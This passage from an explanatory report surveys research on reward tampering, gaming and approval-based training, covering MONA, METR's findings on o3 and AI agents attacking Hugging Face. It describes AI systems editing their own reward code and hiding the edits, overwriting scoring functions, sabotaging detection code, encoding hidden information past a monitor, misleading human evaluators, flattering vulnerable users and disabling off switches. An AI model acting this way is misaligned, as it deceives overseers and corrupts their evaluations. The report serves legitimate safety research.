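The overseer in this task was a neural network that was not designed to recognise tampering. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the researchers trained the overseer to disapprove of tampering. All the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, against 68 per cent for the agent trained on ordinary reward. Decoupling made little difference in this second task, so it seems to help most when the overseer misses tampering.

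Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80 per cent of the overseer's true score in every world, while the version without decoupling did so in 35 per cent.

These results are good evidence that decoupling can work in a trained network, but the experimenters had already solved the problem of finding a good overseer by taking its ratings from the agent trained with reward outside the blocks. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. The later paper on the training method *MONA* cites this work.

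### Which algorithms plan around interference

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran experiments on what happens when a supervisor overrides an agent's actions. This work bears on the difference between change-considering and change-ignoring agents. In their model, the policy proposes an action, and a separate rule determines which action takes place.

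Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get more reward, so anything that affects reward, including the supervisor, influences which policies they keep. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, given enough exploration, instead settles on the policy that would be best if the supervisor never interfered.

Sarsa can either ignore interference or plan around it, depending on how a programmer adapts it. *Virtual Sarsa* updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy and, like Q-learning, ignores interference. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that took place, so it plans around later interference but not around interference with its present choice. Both versions learn about the policy they are currently following, so the difference in their behavior counts against earlier researchers' suspicion that this property determines how an algorithm responds to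 interference.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a world where the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulated task, the agent earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in its reward. In the real task, it earns 2 for completion and 3 for exploiting the flaw. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 of its training runs.

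| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Conduct in simulation | Conduct in reality | Reward from the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3, because the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

The evolution strategy learned to behave well where the supervisor was checking and to exploit the flaw elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

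Theory predicts that change-ignoring agents will accept correction but won't protect themselves from damage. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa showed this trade-off in two grids. In a grid with an off switch, they tended to leave the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In a grid with a bottle of whisky that makes later movements erratic, they drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

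An agent with no reason to prevent a supervisor from overriding it may still tamper with its reward. The block-moving agent trained on ordinary reward in REALab used a form of Q-learning, which gave it no reason to prevent interruptions, but it still learned from the inflated numbers in the register.

### Judging new experience by present values

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the observation-utility idea into a filter for a standard learning algorithm. Their agent checks whether learning from a new experience would make it behave worse by its current values.

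The agent keeps a store of past experiences, a learned model of reward, and an estimate of each action's long-term value. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent. Both train for the same number of steps, but only one uses the new experience. The program then simulates both policies and scores them with the original agent's reward model and value estimates. It adds the experience to the store only if doing so does not lower the score.

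In the Box Moving grid, for example, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5 points. The copy that trains on this reward learns to keep returning to the cell, which moves the box down. The current reward model gives that policy a low score, so the agent discards the experience.

The researchers compared this method with an *Oracle*, an agent trained on the true reward. They used four grids, including a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world from Everitt and colleagues, and three simulated bodies that had to reach or run. One of the bodies, a robot arm, received 50 points for holding still in a hidden region for 15 steps. In all seven tasks, each run ten times, the filtered agents performed about as well as the Oracle, while the unfiltered learners exploited the false rewards.

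The filter needs some initial experience without tampering. For the grids, the researchers collected it in versions where tampering was impossible. For the simulated bodies, random movement was enough because it seldom triggered the false reward. In Box Moving, 300 steps of this initial training prevented exploitation in every run, but the filter did no better than the ordinary algorithm without it.

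A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers trained a reward model on the clean experience, froze it, and let the agent learn from its predictions without a filter. This matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection probably came from the clean data. The method failed badly in a grid where the agent was punished for an offence only when a supervisor was present, though the true score always counted it. In one run with a simulated four-legged body, the agent found errors in the frozen model and drove its predicted reward far above any achievable true score, while its true performance collapsed. This is a small example of the danger Turner sees in searching against a fixed evaluator.

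The filter did not reliably prevent exploitation when it compared the agent before and after a single learning step, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates had already come to favour the false reward. In a grid where a bucket made dry tomatoes look watered, the filter worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. It still judged by present values, but those values had to apply to the actual state of the tomatoes rather than how they looked. The extra calculations also made training on the simulated bodies 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

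If the reward model already rewards a mistake, the filter will accept experience that encourages it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences, which is the weakness predicted in theory for change-considering agents. Their experiments do not test whether the filter would accept a user's correction that conflicts with the agent's current values.

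### Tampering that stops an agent from learning

Two other tests from 2026 found that tampering can prevent an agent from learning a task it could otherwise solve. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied bounded rewards for keeping an internal need satisfied, and gave agents an action that tampered with this signal. All 80 runs in its main test met the criterion for tampering. In one setting, all 20 runs without the tampering action solved the task, but only 1 of 20 did with it. In another, the number fell from 20 to 0.

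The optimal policy in the same study tampers once or twice and still reaches the goal within 13 steps, so the trained agents did worse than an ideal planner would with the same reward. A planner whose reward is limited can still have a reason to finish the task, but a learning algorithm may never learn to finish it once it has found an easier source of reward.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents with an additional reward found by automated search. In a small grid called DoorKey, the agents solved the task in all 20 runs, but in only 4 when a free reset action was added. They learned less well on average than agents trained only on the task's own reward, though that comparison used different runs. The paper calls the result "wireheading-like" but notes that its criterion, more than one press of the reset per episode, is weak because agents easily exceed it in long,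 failed episodes.

### Limits of the small worlds

Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because when the registers were too far away, agents did not learn that they could tamper with them. An agent can also complete the REALab tasks without knowing that the registers exist. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to predict how its user will respond to do its job, and the same predictions would help it manipulate the user.

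There are also far fewer ways to tamper in these worlds than in a real workplace. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", meaning that designers should be very wary of using a method that fails it, but can't assume that a method is safe because it passes. Even small visual changes can affect results. When Opryshko and colleagues displayed ten supervisors instead of one in one grid, without changing the task, their filter became less consistent at detecting harmful experience.

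None of these worlds contains a person the agent could persuade. The users and supervisors are blocks, fixed rules or trained networks, so the experiments mainly test the easy problem of wireheading. Moving a block shifts every rating by the same amount, as the proof for decoupled approval roughly requires. A supervisor persuaded that empty trays are fine would instead rate leaving them empty more highly, and perhaps also the conversation that changed their mind. The proof excludes this self-aggrandizing case.

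## Experiments on language models

Engineers often train language models on people's ratings, so experiments on these models can include an evaluator that the model might persuade. The block worlds had no such evaluator. The experiments always study a trained policy, so a change in its behaviour shows only what the training strengthened.

A language model that writes a program might be rewarded based on tests and a human reviewer's judgment. If it writes code that works only for the cases in the tests, it is gaming a badly specified task, because the tests still run as their designer built them. If it alters the code that counts the passed tests, it is tampering. If it convinces the reviewer that a faulty program works, it is manipulating a rater. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separate gaming from tampering because the remedies differ.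 Gaming calls for a better specified task, and tampering calls for a system in which the model cannot control its own reward signal, but neither remedy makes a reviewer harder to fool.

### Editing the reward code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a test of whether a language model would tamper with its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse conduct, from political flattery to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14 per cent), and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A control model not trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts, compared with about 137 edits expected at the first model's rate.

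The comparison is good evidence that the earlier tasks caused the tampering. The model had never received a reward for editing this code, so it must have generalised from lesser misconduct. Further training against the early misconduct reduced but did not eliminate the tampering. However, the researchers had chosen the earlier tasks to encourage misconduct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the rewards as designed to be hacked and note that the model had a hidden space for its reasoning. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce tampering.

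*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) used more realistic tasks. The researchers gave a newer model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, sometimes by making the test program report a success that had not happened, which is tampering rather than gaming. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this wider misconduct, though the model still learned to cheat.

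The two Anthropic figures are not comparable, because one measures edits to a reward and the other sabotage of a research tool. But together they show that training on smaller offences can lead a network to interfere with an evaluator even where it has never been rewarded for doing so. One would not predict this from incentives alone. The network may have learned something more general than a way to get reward, such as a habit of cheating.

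### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward can tamper with its reward without editing any code. Africa and Ting prove that if honest work earns less than the top grade, an ideal planner would always give itself the top grade, much as a hedonistic agent installs a utility function that always returns 1.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of correctness and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself, but the reward still came from the outside measure. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the model's grade determined its reward.

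The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. When Llama received its own grades as reward for summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. In the other two tasks, grades were close to accuracy or below it when they had no effect on reward.

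Much of the inflation in summaries therefore occurred without any incentive. Part of it may also come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score for using different words. ROUGE doesn't explain the gap between the two self-grading conditions, since both used it.

The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds this kind of tampering easily, but the researchers had made it very easy to find. The algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a response more likely when it earns more reward than usual, so a model that happens to give a high grade becomes more likely to give one again, even without a plan to control its reward. Mistral still solved three-quarters of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades, so tampering did not always replace the task.

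Separating the grade from the reward removes the training incentive to inflate grades. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands how people will use its grades. Such a model might, for example, inflate them to influence whether its developers deploy it. Neither of the small models showed any sign of this, but the experiment was not designed to detect it.

### Learning to please vulnerable users

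The experiments on manipulation use a rater instead of editable code. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the researchers collected rated conversations, trained the model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and used the new model to collect the next round of conversations.

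The conversations covered four kinds of use. In the first, users asked for emotional support while hoping to hear that a harmful habit was acceptable. In the second, they asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail because of a technical error they could not see. In the other two, they asked for advice about a risky choice or asked political questions. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

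At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for the conversations about emotional support, so the researchers repeated that part with a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else. It could tell the groups apart by the user descriptions in its prompt, even when those descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

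Training led to this division because a model gets the highest total rating by encouraging harmful habits only in the 2 per cent of users who approve of such encouragement. Encouraging them in everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent. The behaviour is therefore hard to find by testing a model on typical users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

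Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples of good behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filter often helped, but in the booking task it shifted the model's manipulation from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one.

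When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes also expressed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This does not establish that the model planned to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning need not describe the process that produced its answer. The training had not used written reasoning, so the model may have been making excuses for responses that training on the ratings had already made likely.

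Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are old and small by the standards of 2026. A newer model may recognise harmful advice more reliably, but it may also be better at identifying which users will reward it, so the size of the effect in the 2024 models does not predict its size in current ones. The conclusion that depends least on the model is that average ratings can improve while a small group of users receives much worse treatment.

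### Misleading human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model better at misleading real people. They used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, engineers train a second network (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to get high predicted ratings. The reward model acts as a learned overseer.

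In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a general reward model built from the preferences of a public website's users, and once with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

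The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
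|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate. The question-answering model gave more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

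The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). The result therefore doesn't seem to come from a few careless evaluators. When the researchers used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the model misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

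However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so an evaluator could not read one carefully in the three minutes allowed. With more time, the same people might have caught many of the errors. The study is most relevant to overseers who know much less about a task than the model does. Wen and colleagues did not test how the effect varies with an evaluator's ability.

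The evaluators' errors do not show that the model was trying to deceive them, since it had no contact with them during training. The evaluators shared weaknesses with the reward model or the simple tests, so answers that exploited those weaknesses also misled the evaluators. This resembles Turner's objection to approval-directed agents, in which a search for high ratings finds whatever the evaluator overrates. Training can have this effect through many small adjustments, even if the network itself never searches for flaws in the evaluator.

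Such answers were also hard to detect from inside the network. Earlier researchers had trained a detector that almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a model deliberately trained to write them, but a similar one did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF. A method that detects deliberately planted deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

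### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* changes how credit for a rating passes back through a series of actions. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary RL, training adjusts the action *a* in state *s* to increase

r(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA drops the later rewards and adjusts the action to increase only

rᴵ(*s*, *a*) + rᴬ(*s*, *a*).

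Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Google DeepMind's MONA paper distinguishes *single-step* from *multi-step* reward hacking. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two actions, none of which would get the unwanted reward alone. For instance, an early action might weaken a test and a later one exploit the weakness. MONA gives the early action no credit for the later reward, so the overseer doesn't have to notice that the two actions are connected.

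The paper proves this with a causal influence diagram. An ordinary RL agent choosing an action can have an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the state the action directly affects and the two rewards for that action. One of these rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent may still gain by making a bad action look good. The proof applies to agents that maximise the stated objectives, so experiments are needed to show what a trained network learns from them.

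### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The first experiment shows how ordinary RL can teach a model to weaken its own evaluator. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem, wrote tests for it, and wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

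In an invented example, suppose that an easy set of tests and a thorough set are both entirely correct, and each earns 0.1. The program passes all the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary RL credits the easy tests with 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 and the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so it rewards writing easy tests. MONA credits the test-writing step with 0.1 in either case, so it gives the model no incentive to make the tests easier, though this particular score also gives it no incentive to make them more thorough.

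Models trained with ordinary RL wrote trivial tests and programs that did well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned less training reward, but their programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers repeated both kinds of training ten times. Both used the same ratings, so better information about the hack does not explain MONA's better results.

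The researchers told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. In early versions of this experiment, the model rarely tried any form of reward hacking, and even ordinary RL produced safe behaviour. The final result therefore shows what happens when a model tries reward hacking, rather than how often an ordinary coding assistant would try it.

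In the second experiment, a model first rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

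Under ordinary RL, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey the nationality indirectly, by describing the same financial facts favourably for one nationality and doubtfully for another. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on its performance.

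The monitor did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its score and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but ordinary RL still taught it to convey the information indirectly. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, which made the indirect method easier to learn. A developer who avoids training against a monitor may therefore still get a model whose written reasoning hides what determines its decisions.

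The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid instead of a language model because it allowed longer plans. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points at every step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results for neural networks, taken from data the MONA researchers had released. Ordinary RL produced the double score in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases and never the double score. MONA could also remove the camera-blocking habit from an agent that had already learned it.

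The researchers had less success with another environment, in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The bidders sometimes tried to coordinate, but under both methods they ended up bidding as high as they could afford. This result shows that ordinary RL doesn't always find a profitable multi-step strategy. It doesn't count against MONA, since there was no lasting reward hack to prevent.

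### What MONA costs

An overseer cannot usefully approve a plan that they do not understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* suggests that its method would probably not find such a move, because the overseer would not have seen the point of it. The paper accepts this loss because an incomprehensible move by an agent with an imperfect reward may be a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer can't always tell which.

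The loss depends on the quality of the approval. The paper proves that if the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible action, then an agent that perfectly follows the MONA objective will do at least as well as the expert. The agent chooses the action after which the expert would do best, which may be better than the action the expert would choose. If the estimates instead assume the best possible actions from then on, MONA finds a policy as good as any that ordinary RL could find. Both results measure success by the reward being used, so they don't show that the reward is right.

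In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed credit for rewards several steps ahead to do the task well. Extending that credit far enough brought back the camera-blocking, but even with large errors there was a middle range in which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. A designer may be able to use such a range, but finding it in a less transparent setting would require some way to recognise the hacking.

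The paper advises developers to improve their monitoring first, and does not recommend MONA for current systems. It reserves MONA for cases where developers expect to miss serious failures or where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. This advice dates from January 2025, when the researchers considered most reward hacking detectable and repairable.

### How the overseer reaches a judgement

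MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action by its expected usefulness, not by what happened after it. In the loan task, the researchers tried an alternative that seemed reasonable. A copy of the model that stayed fixed during training made the final decision from the rewritten application, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the rewriting. The model again learned to convey nationality through its choice of words, because this led the copy to make better-rewarded decisions.

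*MONA* arranges possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predict whether it would help them finish the task themselves | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predict how useful it will be if the agent continues | An action may look more useful than it is |
| Ask a more capable predictor | The predictor may foresee a successful hack without saying that it is one |
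| Finish the task themselves in a simulation and look at the reward | The agent may steer them into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent may use any hack that works there |
| Wait for the real outcome | Training becomes equivalent to ordinary RL |

For example, a bank might ask a prediction market how well a rewritten application will serve its purpose. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who trusted that prediction would approve the rewriting. Better predictions can make approval less safe if they count the benefits of actions that the overseer would reject if they understood them.

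### Failures within a single step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one action. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, which would directly raise the reward for that step. The paper suggests making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and smaller than any action that could do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small the steps would need to be for a system much more capable than its overseer.

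The studies of manipulation show why this limit matters. RLHF usually rates one response at a time, so it already resembles MONA. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were misled by single responses, and Williams and colleagues' model gave harmful encouragement in conversations about emotional support that were one exchange long. MONA would not have removed the incentive for either behavior. It might have helped with Williams and colleagues' conversations about risky choices, where the model's first answer influenced what the user did and therefore how the user later rated the model.

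Removing the reward for multi-step plans also doesn't guarantee that a trained model won't make them. An agent may take an action for its immediate rating and later find that the action has made a hack possible. A model may also have acquired aims from other training and pursue them over many steps, even though MONA never rewards this. In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a related objection to short-sighted training, that a network might learn to plan ahead within its own processing. The MONA experiments don't test this possibility, because they compare what two training rules reinforce, which doesn't show what a network is aiming at.

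None of the language-model studies tests the idealised designs, because the experimenters knew which responses they had rewarded but not how the networks chose them. Testing Demski's reinforcement-learning agent would require a system known to rank its plans by predicted reward, and testing an approval-directed agent would require one known to choose actions by predicted approval. A model that tampers may simply be repeating a response that earned reward, and one that behaves well under MONA may be doing so without predicting its overseer's approval.

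### Replacing the ideal overseer

The overseer in the neural-network version of Camera Dropbox gave nearly perfect advice, because the researchers calculated that advice from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath tried replacing this overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking. The agent's approval reward was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 70 per cent chance of belonging to intended behaviour and a 20 per cent chance of belonging to hacking would earn 0.5.

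The best run produced no camera-blocking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. An agent that does nothing useful until the 50-step limit loses 0.5 points. This one lost 0.363 on average, so it probably ran out of time in most attempts. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The lack of hacking is therefore weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

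Heath also trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. He did not repeat the original comparison between MONA and ordinary RL from scratch or extend the two language-model experiments. His classifiers also had to learn to recognise hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to. With more training, the agent might learn the intended task, or it might find actions that the classifiers overrate and start blocking the camera again.

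## Observation: deployed systems and people

No deployed system is a pure example of any of the three designs, and behavior seldom reveals the motive behind it. Observation is still useful because it shows how evaluators fail in ordinary use, under conditions that experiments can only imitate.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

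OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI did not report how much.

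Changing the weights on reward signals can be enough to reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If user ratings carry a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If they carry half, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points.

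The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could block a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the model, but that trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings used in training, so it was poor evidence about whether the model was pleasing users in ways that were bad for them. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good, which in effect gives more weight to judges whom the model has not been flattering.

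The rating buttons worked as OpenAI had designed them, but users rated each response after reading it, so the response could influence the beliefs they used to judge it. A user who has just read that their suspicions are justified is in much the same position as the persuaded warehouse supervisor. The experiments with simulated users had produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions.

A learned evaluator can also mislead training without anyone influencing it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a harmless case from that year in which several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Engineers then used some of those answers to train further models,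 which strengthened the habit. Turner's warning about searching for whatever an evaluator overrates concerns this kind of error, though a subtle flaw in an argument would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

Approving actions one at a time also has a weakness in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

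### Interfering with scorers

Clearer cases of tampering come from tests of models that write software. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran many such tests on OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one run in which o3 replaced the function that judged its answers with one that always reported success. In another, it redefined the test for equality so that comparing its output with the correct answer always returned true.

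METR found reward hacking, including tampering and other kinds of cheating, in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one task in that collection. This may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second collection, although METR also suggests those tasks may have been harder. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

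Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this. After one run in which o3 planned to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also added instructions to a task on which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs. The rate stayed at 80 per cent when METR told it not to cheat, fell to 70 per cent when METR told it not to reward hack, and rose to 95 per cent when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. Each was tested in only 20 runs, so the difference between 80 and 95 per cent is three runs, which is weak evidence that the last request backfired.

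METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, and infers that o3 had learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. A reinforcement-learning agent in Demski's sense that correctly understood its situation would have gained no reward by tampering with these scorers. The behaviour therefore fits Turner's account of training at least as well as it fits a planner that pursues reward. It also falls short of the evidence Turner asked for, because o3 cheated in most runs on a few tasks but very rarely across the larger collection.

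A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, comes closer to identifying what o3 pursues. As Rogero summarises it, the researchers trained o3 further to give it assumptions about the preferences of users, developers and the grading algorithm, then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This supports the view that some training teaches a network to model its grader and serve it, though doing what a grader prefers is different from taking control of it.

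Models also cheat outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding work for cases where models lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. The evaluator in such work is often the person who asked for the program, and a false report of success directly influences that person's judgement.

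By June 2026, cheating by models had begun to interfere with measuring their abilities. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

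| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Its examples mostly involve finding out what the scorer would accept, such as by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer, so they are closer to gaming than to tampering. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

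In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' reasoning and messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not included such a check.

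The agents were therefore acting on an explicit model of their evaluator, as the theory predicts for a planner that seeks a high score, although the model was partly wrong. But some took risks with their own tasks to provide information that might help the others, which fits the theory less well because an agent pursuing only its own score would not normally do so. A few had little to lose because they already expected the scorer to disqualify them. Most of the evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

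### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

The Hugging Face agents expected a scorer to examine their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might also read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. The agents may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to train its models on their *chains of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning they write out while working.

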